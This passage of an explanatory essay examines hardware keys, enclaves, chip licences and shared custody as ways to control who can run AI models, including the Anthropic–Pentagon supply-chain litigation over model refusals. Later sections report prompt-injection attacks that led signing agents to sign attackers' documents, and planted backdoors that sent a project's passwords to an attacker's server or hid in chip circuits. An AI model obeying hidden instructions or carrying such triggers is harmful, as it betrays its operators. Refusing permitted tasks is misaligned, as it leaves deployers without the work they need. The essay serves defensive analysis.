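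Anthropic had no such gate. The California court found it undisputed that the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the department had deployed it. Anthropic also could not see the department's prompts. A deployed model does not change by itself, and each new version is a separate model that the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The two prohibitions were in the contract, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The government withdrew its claim that Anthropic had secret access, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

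In August 2026 the court ruled for Anthropic, holding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The court also found that the designation did not meet the terms of the statute Hegseth had used, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. It added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

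On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a parallel designation 2–1. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the court applied a different statute, which covers actions by "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. The majority accepted that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design," as the Associated Press reported in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." They also said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling.

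The two courts heard much the same facts about technical access but weighed them differently. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the department's version of Claude after deployment. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. It also cited tasks the model had refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. PJ Media says some of the refusals involved threat assessments and intercepted material describing violence.

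The department reasonably argues that a military commander needs to know beforehand whether a tool will work, and that a refusal does the same damage whatever the maker's motive. But the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company would also become a security risk for saying it would cut off a government customer who doesn't pay. The reasoning is hard to limit to one company because every maker trains its models.

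Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

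A hardware key would have given the department little control it didn't already have. Even without one, the maker could not withdraw or alter a deployed model. A gate that opened only for weights the department had signed would have blocked unwanted updates, but the department's approval process already did that. The maker's remaining influence came from training, which ended before delivery. Unlocking a model with the correct key does not remove a hidden backdoor or the model's learned refusals to do certain tasks.

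The case has a clearer lesson for gates that makers control. If the influence a maker gains by training a model is enough to make it a security risk, the power to refuse the next renewal would be much stronger evidence of that risk. A maker might have to give up that power to sell to such a customer.

### Why makers keep the key

In commercial systems, the maker normally sets the conditions. In NVIDIA's design, the enterprise still controls what goes into the model, where the answers go and how long it keeps them. Fortanix's *How Can Enterprises Deploy Proprietary AI Model On Premises*, a vendor's description of a similar product, says of enterprises, "They never have custody of the keys." The product also doesn't let any operator override a refusal.

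The first reason is to prevent theft, because the maker loses control of the model once a single copy of the plain weights leaks. A gate also lets the maker charge for use of the model or cut off access when a contract expires. Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that a maker should combine a TEE with a lock on the model itself, so that the weights are useless if they leave the protected hardware.

Makers also want to prevent misuse. People who can fine-tune a model can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment that did so with ten training examples for less than $0.20. If the weights stay encrypted outside a TEE that runs only approved inference software, the customer can't fine-tune them. But the experiment also worked on a closed model through its maker's paid fine-tuning service, so holding the key doesn't prevent this misuse if the maker lets customers fine-tune the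 model.

Finally, the maker may discover a danger after release. A maker with a key can then withdraw the model from every customer, as the renewals in the Weight Custody Manifest allow, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. This is a serious objection to giving deployers sole control, because a deployer that nobody can overrule may keep using a model its maker knows is faulty if replacing it would be expensive.

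The mechanism that lets a maker withdraw a dangerous model also lets it shut off a deployer's model in a commercial dispute, which is what the deployer fears. The key service receives no information about the maker's reason, only its refusal to renew. A contract can limit the permitted reasons, but the deployer would have to enforce it in court while the model was switched off.

### A custodian with an off-switch

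A custodian could hold the key on behalf of someone else, or under rules that neither the maker nor the deployer can change alone. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, and Mithril Security, a start-up, built a small demonstration. In their scenario, a custodian has a powerful model that a borrower wants to run on the borrower's own machines, but the custodian does not trust the borrower with the weights.

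Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes the exchange. The borrower starts a program in an Intel SGX enclave (a TEE for a single program), which doesn't yet contain the model. The enclave sends an attestation to the custodian's server, and the two set up an encrypted connection. The custodian then sends the model and a limit on the number of queries. Before each inference, the enclave checks that the user is within the limit. Once the user reaches it, they have to ask the custodian for more queries.

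The custodian can stop the model by shutting down its own server, after which the enclave refuses all further queries. The custodian doesn't need to send the borrower's machine a command, which the borrower could block. A crash of the custodian's server also stops the model.

The demonstration ran COVIDNet, a medical image classifier, and blocked both a user who had reached the limit and a user whose custodian had switched off access. This showed that the software followed its rules when everyone cooperated. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) acknowledges that the system was not necessarily ready for use, because it ran on ordinary Intel processors instead of GPUs and some hardware attacks needed further work. A borrower who owns the machine could also use the memory-bus attacks of 2025.

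The Future of Life Institute suggests that a country such as the United States could lease advanced models to its allies in this way. The ally would keep its data private, and the lender would keep control of its weights. The lender could also switch the model off, so a hospital or ministry using the model in the borrowing country would depend on another government's goodwill.

A custodian with no stake in the model's sales might be a fairer judge than the maker. But it needs a reason to act correctly and the resources to stay online, and the demonstration provides neither. The demonstration is also designed to control the borrower. A deployer could become the custodian instead of the borrower by leasing its own fine-tuned model to a contractor.

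### Licences built into chips

Governments are more interested in controlling the chips that run powerful models than any one model. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a policy proposal from a US think tank, argues that verification built into chips could let the US export chips and AI capabilities widely while keeping detailed guarantees about their use. Gomes also favours hardware controls, arguing that restricting access to open models may push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised services, while verified hardware would let countries without large data centres use those models under some oversight.

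Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI chip. Each block does some simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and does it only while it has an allowance:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero. The block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever has the authority to approve its use.
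2. The authoriser signs the number with a private key. The signature is the licence.
3. The block verifies the signature with a public key built into its circuits and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops working until it receives a new licence.

An old licence can't be reused because the random number changes every time. The main design stores no secret on the chip, so an attacker has nothing to extract by measuring its power use or emissions. Each block performs a check that can't be removed by editing software. An attacker would have to physically alter most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

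A block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Petrie's estimate that a chip has to send about 10 kB of random numbers seems less reliable. At 16 bytes each, 10 kB is enough for only 625 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would send 160 kB. The amount matters to operators of isolated data centres, who may suspect that outgoing data contains something else.

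No chip with the proposed blocks exists. New chips take years to develop, and replacing the old ones takes longer. Petrie leaves open who should authorise the chips, but suggests national regulators or the members of an international agreement.

That choice would be hard to reverse. The public key is part of the circuit, which Petrie prefers because nobody can then misconfigure it, but this also means a deployer that bought the chip could not replace the government's key with its own. The basic licence also applies to the whole chip, so an authoriser could shut down every network on it but could not permit one and refuse another. Petrie suggests that later versions might tie licences to particular weights.

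Gomes describes a more flexible hardware proposal called FlexHEG, which would attach a tamper-proof processor to an AI chip and let anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states set the rules. A deployer could then set its own rules. FlexHEG would still need cooperation from a very small number of companies, because Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips and TSMC manufactures them.

### Depending on whoever holds the key

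The other parties must rely on each key holder. The more machines one key controls, the more damage its holder can do by mistake, under pressure or on purpose. An attacker also gains more by compromising that holder than by attacking any single machine. Researchers quoted by Slashdot in 2024 warned that a badly implemented remote off-switch for chips could become a target for cybercriminals.

Petrie considers what would happen if an attacker stole or destroyed a licensing key. A thief could issue unlimited licences, so the off-switch would no longer work. Destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips that depend on it. Keeping backups in several places makes the key harder to destroy but easier to steal. Using different keys for different batches of chips limits the damage from theft or destruction.

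Ordinary outages are more likely. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery in an emergency. If each licence lasts three days and the chip gets a new one every day, the chip has at least two days left when a connection fails. However, a stolen chip may also run for up to three days.

Longer licences don't help after a power cut, because the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip restarts. If a storm knocked out a data centre's electricity and network connection, and the power returned first, every chip would be unusable until the connection was restored. A deployer planning for emergencies would need some way to get licences on site.

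Gomes proposes that a machine that misses a scheduled check should lose some of its capabilities instead of shutting down at once. A hospital could then continue urgent work during an outage. But a thief could also keep using the remaining capabilities, so the rule only makes sense where a limited model is much less dangerous than a full one.

A deployer that holds its own key doesn't depend on an outsider's server, but it still has to avoid losing the key. It can wrap the model key separately for two or three chips and store the chips in different buildings. If it loses all of them, it can download an open model again, but it will have to repeat its own fine-tuning.

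### Sharing the key

Several key holders can share control of a model. In an m-of-n arrangement, at least m of the n holders must approve its use. Slashdot's account of the 2024 proposals compares this joint approval to the locks on nuclear weapons, which are meant to stop one person from launching an attack alone.

A standard method, Shamir's secret sharing, splits the key itself. For two of three holders, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the key is 7, and count modulo 11, so that numbers start again from 0 after 10. The organiser picks a random slope, say 4, and gives each holder one point on the line:

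f(x) = 7 + 4x mod 11

f(1) = 0, f(2) = 4, f(3) = 8

The first two holders can compare their points, see that the slope is 4, and subtract it from 0 to go back one step, which gives −4, or 7 modulo 11. Any other pair gets the same answer. One holder alone learns nothing, since a line through a single point can cross the axis at any of the 11 values. Real systems use much larger numbers.

The choice of m changes the risk of an outage and the risk of theft in opposite directions. Suppose that each of three independent holders is available 99% of the time. If the model needs all three, the chance that it can run is

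0.99³ = 0.9703, or 97.0%

If any two are enough, it can run when all three are available or when exactly one is missing:

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.9997, or 99.97%

The table also assumes that a thief has a 1% chance of getting the share of any given holder, again independently.

| Holders needed | Availability | Time unavailable per year | Chance that a thief gets enough shares | Refusals needed to stop the model |
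|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9999% | 32 seconds | 2.97% | 3 |
| Any two | 99.97% | 2.6 hours | 0.03% | 2 |
| All three | 97.0% | 10.8 days | 0.0001% | 1 |

A single holder would be unavailable for 3.7 days a year and would have a 1% chance of losing the key to theft. Requiring all three holders is safer against theft but nearly three times worse for outages. Requiring two of three improves on a single holder on both counts, which explains its appeal. These figures depend heavily on the holders being independent of one another. If all three use the same cloud company, and it fails 0.5% of the time, any arrangement would lose at least about 44 hours of service a year.

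A split key is also vulnerable when the holders recombine it, because the machine that does this then has the whole key, and an attacker who controls that machine no longer needs the holders. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a forum proposal, would combine the shares inside a program obfuscated so that nobody running it could read the key. The model would compute on encrypted data, and holders who saw bad behaviour could stop it permanently by destroying enough shares, for example two of three if two are needed to rebuild the key. The scheme relies on homomorphic encryption and a form of program obfuscation, neither of which is yet practical for large networks.

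Separate signatures are simpler. Each holder keeps a complete signing key in its own secure element, and the TEE or chip runs the model only if it receives valid signatures from two of the three holders. Nobody assembles a master key. Petrie recommends this kind of quorum to protect against theft of licensing keys. An attacker who compromised the hardware that counts the signatures could still bypass the rule.

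Equal shares may not suit the parties. If the maker, the deployer and a custodian each hold one share and any two can approve, the maker and the custodian can run the model against the deployer's wishes. The deployer and the custodian can also overrule the maker, which loses its power to withdraw a dangerous model. Requiring all three to approve would give each a veto, including the maker and the custodian, whose vetoes the deployer wanted to avoid.

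A better rule for the deployer would require its agreement and that of either the maker or the custodian. The deployer could then stop the model alone, while the other two could stop it only by acting together. If each holder is available 99% of the time, the model could run 98.99% of the time. Most of the lost time comes from the deployer's own key, so a second secure element for that key at another site would raise the model's availability to 99.98%.

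For an open model, the deployer can divide the key among its own staff without involving outsiders. A hospital might give signing chips to its medical director, its head of security and its head of computing, and require signatures from any two. No single employee could then start the model on a new machine, and the loss of one chip would not interrupt treatment. The officers would have to sign regularly, though, or let an automatic service sign for them. A service that signs every request adds no human judgement, so the hospital might require two officers to approve each new machine and leave hourly renewals to software that any two officers can switch off.

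## What stays uncontrolled when the gate works?

Suppose a hospital's signing chips are secure, nobody can remove the gate from its diagnostic model, and two officers approve every machine that runs it. The hospital then controls where its copy runs and for how long. The gate doesn't control what people ask the model, what the model answers, or what anyone does with other copies. It also adds a new way for the model to fail, since a machine that is otherwise working can lose its key.

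### Misuse through an authorised session

The clearest evidence about misuse comes from digital signatures. AI agents increasingly sign code changes and documents for the people who operate them, often with private keys stored in ordinary files. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, moved the keys into a hardware keystore, such as a TPM or an HSM. This prevents an attacker from reading the keys, but the agent can still request signatures. The hardware can't distinguish requests that came from the operator from those caused by an instruction that an attacker hid in an email the agent was reading. Security researchers call this a confused-deputy problem.

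Sambrook and Sovio gave signing tasks to three language models that tend to follow hidden instructions. They ran 48 attacks on each model with no protection beyond the keystore. The attacks succeeded 14.6%, 16.7% and 22.9% of the time, but these rates include attempts to steal a key from a plain file, which the table shows separately.

| Attacker's aim | Where the key was | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
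| Get the agent to sign a different document | Keystore | 16 of 72 (22.2%) |
| Get it to sign an extra document first | Keystore | 2 of 36 (5.6%) |
| Get it to reveal the private key | Plain file | 8 of 36 (22.2%) |

With the key in the keystore, attackers still obtained a false signature in 18 of 108 attempts (16.7%). This rate depends heavily on the model, so it isn't a general one. Qwen2.5-72B signed the wrong document in 11 of 24 trials and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in one. A fourth model, which Sambrook and Sovio left out of the totals, resisted 47 of 48 attacks. The keystore in these tests was a software emulator, but a real chip would have signed the same requests.

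The most reliable remedy tested was to have the operator register a digest of the intended document before the agent read anything from outside. The system then refused to sign any other document, and when the keys were also in the keystore, none of 144 attacks succeeded. If the operator can't know the document in advance, a person has to approve each signature. Using a second language model to judge whether each request matched the operator's instructions was a poor substitute. It blocked none of 60 attempts in which the attacker's document had a plausible file name.

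The problem also applies to inference, although the experiment tested only signing. Once the key is available, a gated network processes any input from an authorised session, even if an intruder is using a doctor's login. If the gated network is an agent that reads email, an attacker can influence it by sending a message, without touching the machine or the key.

The remedy applies here only in part, because nobody can register a digest of an answer they don't yet know. A hospital could instead restrict the inputs by having its scanners sign each image and the TEE refuse any image without a valid signature. A chat model has no comparable list of approved questions. A person can't approve every forward pass at 50 tokens a second, but can approve the few actions that follow, such as a payment or a change of treatment.

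### A backdoor behind an intact gate

Someone else may also have planted a backdoor in the network, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In October 2026, *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, by the security company ProjectDiscovery, described planting one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. "Abliterated" models are ones that people have edited so that they no longer refuse requests. Many users download them without knowing what else the editor changed.

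The researchers spent less than $50 fine-tuning the model on a few hundred examples, some of which they had altered. They then ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model responded normally to all 50 ordinary requests and showed the hidden behaviour in all 50 tests containing a trigger phrase the researchers had chosen. In the demonstration, it sent a project's passwords and access keys to a server they controlled. Part of the attack was stored on a website, so months later the site's owner could still change the attack's behaviour without editing the model's weights.

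The backdoor would work just as well if a deployer encrypted this model under its own key and released it only to approved TEEs. Authentication tags would protect the backdoor from alteration. The result is unlikely to depend on one model, because Mada reports planting backdoors in five open-weight models of different designs in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*.

Ordinary testing has little chance of finding such a trigger. If the trigger is any three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹² possibilities, and trying a million a day would take about 2,700 years. Researchers have looked for faster methods. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. One method searches the weights for statistical oddities and works best on small networks.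 Another, trigger inversion, works backwards from the network's behaviour to find an input that sets off the backdoor. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, but it needs much more computing.

Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is infeasible for large language models, and that nobody can yet remove a known backdoor and be confident that nothing remains. Detection may improve, since Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes properties of language-model backdoors that could lead to a practical scanner for open-weight models.

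For some networks, though, there is a mathematical limit. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) studies networks whose first layer uses fixed random weights to reduce many inputs to fewer numbers. Suppose this layer reduces three inputs to one number, using the weights 5.1, 2.8 and −8.0. The input (20, 40, 10) gives 134. Adding 1 to every input gives 133.9, almost the same, because the three weights nearly cancel. Adding (1, 1, −1) instead gives 149.9.

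A dishonest trainer can choose a network's weights so that they nearly cancel for one secret combination of input values. Adding that combination to any input then barely changes the network's answer, which could help someone disguise an input that the network should recognise. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, finding such a combination is infeasible when the network has thousands of inputs. They also prove that the altered weights follow nearly the same distribution as honest ones, so no test can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The proof requires whole-number inputs and later layers that neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences, so it doesn't cover today's language models, but it does rule out a scanner that detects such weights in every network.

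### Splitting the backdoor between model and chip

An attacker can also divide a backdoor so that the weights alone contain no harmful behaviour. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, did this for image classifiers in three steps:

1. The attacker edits between one and three neurons so that they give unusually high values when a small square appears in the picture. The edits barely affect the network's answers.
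2. A circuit added to the accelerator monitors a few bits of those neurons' values.
3. When the bits show that the square is present, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen category above all the others.

The edited networks put at most 0.6% of the pictures with the square into the attacker's category on normal hardware, and 93–100% on hardware with the added circuits. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than three percentage points. Two scanners for backdoored models flagged none of the networks, because the networks gave correct answers when tested alone. At least 89% of the attacks still worked after retraining.

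The chip is hard to inspect too. Amgain and colleagues estimate that the added circuits would increase its area by at most 0.1%. They argue that this is too little to detect amid normal manufacturing variation, but they didn't test any hardware detection methods. An attacker could also add a counter that keeps the backdoor inactive until the chip has run a set number of inferences. The errors would then look like a fault in an ageing device.

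The attack requires a dishonest supplier of custom accelerators. Amgain and colleagues exclude ordinary GPUs and processors, so a deployer using standard server hardware is outside the attack's scope. But HPNN's sign flips and Tessera's decryption engine both need custom circuits, and a deployer that ordered such a chip for its gate would have to trust the designer and manufacturer not to add anything else.

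### What a signature proves

A signature on a model file shows who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a specification for signing models, and planned to add information such as the sources of the training data. The signature check would fail if someone altered Alibaba's model and passed it off as the original, but the same person could validly sign the altered version if they published it under their own name.

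Microsoft and NVIDIA advise deployers to verify signatures because "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves" (quoted in Help Net Security). But knowing who published a file doesn't show how the model behaves. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. Code for a US defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable. A genuine copy with a valid signature would do the same, and the signature couldn't show whether anyone had intended it.

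The signature may not cover the file that the deployer runs. Many people use a quantised model, whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits to save memory. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular collections of such models in the GGUF format. None came with enough published information for an outsider to repeat the conversion exactly. The person who made the quantised file can sign it, but that doesn't prove that the file is faithful to the original.

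Liu and Tsai then tried to repeat the conversion for four collections that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in a common 4-bit format. After working out two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on one type of processor and five of eight on another. Exact conversion is therefore often possible, and publishers could make it easy to verify by recording those settings. A deployer can avoid the problem by downloading the signed original, quantising it and signing the result. Neither approach would reveal a backdoor already in the original.

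Model files also come with templates that format the user's input and with other supporting code. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these parts that works even when the weights have a valid signature. Signing the entire package and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack, but according to the paper, publishers of open models rarely do this. A deployer's gate should therefore cover the templates and code as well as the weights.

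In one of HAMLOCK's scenarios, the deployer trains a clean network and sends it to a chip supplier, who edits the weights while installing them. Comparing the installed weights with the deployer's signed original would reveal the change, but Amgain and colleagues consider it practically impossible to read the weights back from the finished device.

### Other copies of the same model

A deployer's gate controls only the deployer's copy of a model. GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, has a licence that sets no limits on use and requires no registration, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*. The AI platform Hugging Face used the model in July 2026 to analyse a break-in, after the safety guardrails of leading US models had blocked the work. If a bank put GLM 5.2 behind a hardware key and later found that it helped criminals write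 convincing fraud letters, the bank could stop its copy within minutes, but the criminals could keep using theirs.

The bank's gate would still protect its private fine-tuning. Suppose the public model classifies 80% of the bank's suspicious payments correctly, and the fine-tuned version 90%. Someone who steals the encrypted file but not the key can download the public model and classify 80% correctly. The gate prevents the thief from gaining the extra ten percentage points, at least until an authorised user trains an imitation on the fine-tuned model's answers.

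The gate also can't stop the bank's staff from running the public model on an unapproved laptop, but the bank could prevent that copy from blocking or releasing payments. The bank's approved TEE would sign every answer, and the payment system would ignore answers without a valid signature. This is an inference from how signatures and TEEs work, not a published design.

### When a machine loses its key

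A gate can fail in three ways: the network stops, it visibly rejects its input, or it gives wrong answers without warning. Sambrook and Sovio's system refuses to sign if a person doesn't approve a request in time. A wrong refusal there usually means a late signature, but a refusal can do much more harm when a network is steering a car.

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) uses a gated network to process 20 camera images a second. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs five seconds and 75 metres to stop, and the network has to process 100 more images in that time. If the gate needs the key for every image, then without the key the car would lose its ability to interpret camera images after one twentieth of a second.

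Requesting authorisation from the chip for each image would be too slow. A signature from the TPM that Sambrook and Sovio tested takes about 0.35 seconds, during which the car travels more than ten metres. The chip could instead authorise images in batches, with the car requesting the next batch while it is still authorised to process 200 images. If the chip doesn't respond within a second, the car can process another 180 images, which takes nine seconds. That is enough time to brake to a stop, but not always enough to find a safe place to stop.

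The table compares how the main types of gate would behave. Its entries are inferred from the designs, which mostly protect makers' property, rather than from tests on vehicles or medical devices.

| Gate | What happens without the right key | Chance of a safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Key decrypts the weights at start-up, with an authentication tag | The network won't start, but one already running continues | Good, unless the computer restarts on the road |
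| TEE with a renewable lease | The network runs until the lease expires, then stops | Good, if the first failed renewal triggers a warning |
| Signed permission for each batch of forward passes | The network stops at the end of the batch | Good only if the reserve is long enough |
| TEE computes part of every forward pass | The network stops at once if the TEE stops | Poor without a backup system |
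| Network trained to refuse (SpanKey) | The network usually answers "reject" | Fair, if the rest of the system treats this as an alarm |
| Key bits set signs or the order of weights | The network gives wrong answers and no error | Poor, unless the device tests for a wrong key |

The driver gets the most warning if the car renews its lease early. If the car renews an hour-long lease every ten minutes, the driver has 50 minutes after the first failed renewal to finish a short trip or stop somewhere safe.

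Errors that give no warning are the most dangerous. If a road-sign network were as accurate with a wrong key as the best of Li and colleagues' locked digit networks, it would misread about 13 of every 100 signs, and the car would get no warning that would make it slow down.

The device could check for this fault by running stored images with known answers. If a wrong key changes one answer in 20, the device needs 90 images for a 99% chance of noticing, which takes 4.5 seconds at 20 images a second. Comparing exact scores instead of categories would need far fewer images, because a wrong key usually changes the scores even when the top category stays the same.

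An even simpler safeguard is to store a digest of the correct key and compare it with the key in use. An attacker could delete this check, but it is meant to protect the rightful user from using a wrong key by accident. It is safe only if the key is long and random, because an attacker could use the digest to confirm guesses at a short one. Clifford and colleagues' method of disguising wrong keys slows such guessing, but it would also hide a wrong key from the owner.

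The right response to a lost key also depends on what the network does. If a diagnostic program loses its key, it can stop and leave the scan to a radiologist. An insulin pump can't stop for long, because the patient still needs insulin, and repeating the last dose could be dangerous if that dose was unusually large. A safer design would switch to a fixed rate set by a doctor and sound an alarm.

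The part of the pump that delivers a fixed dose has to work without the key. Anyone could then copy it, but such a simple program contains little worth stealing. The car likewise needs a basic braking system outside the gate. Sharing the key among several holders would make emergencies in which the key is unavailable rarer, but the device would still need a backup.
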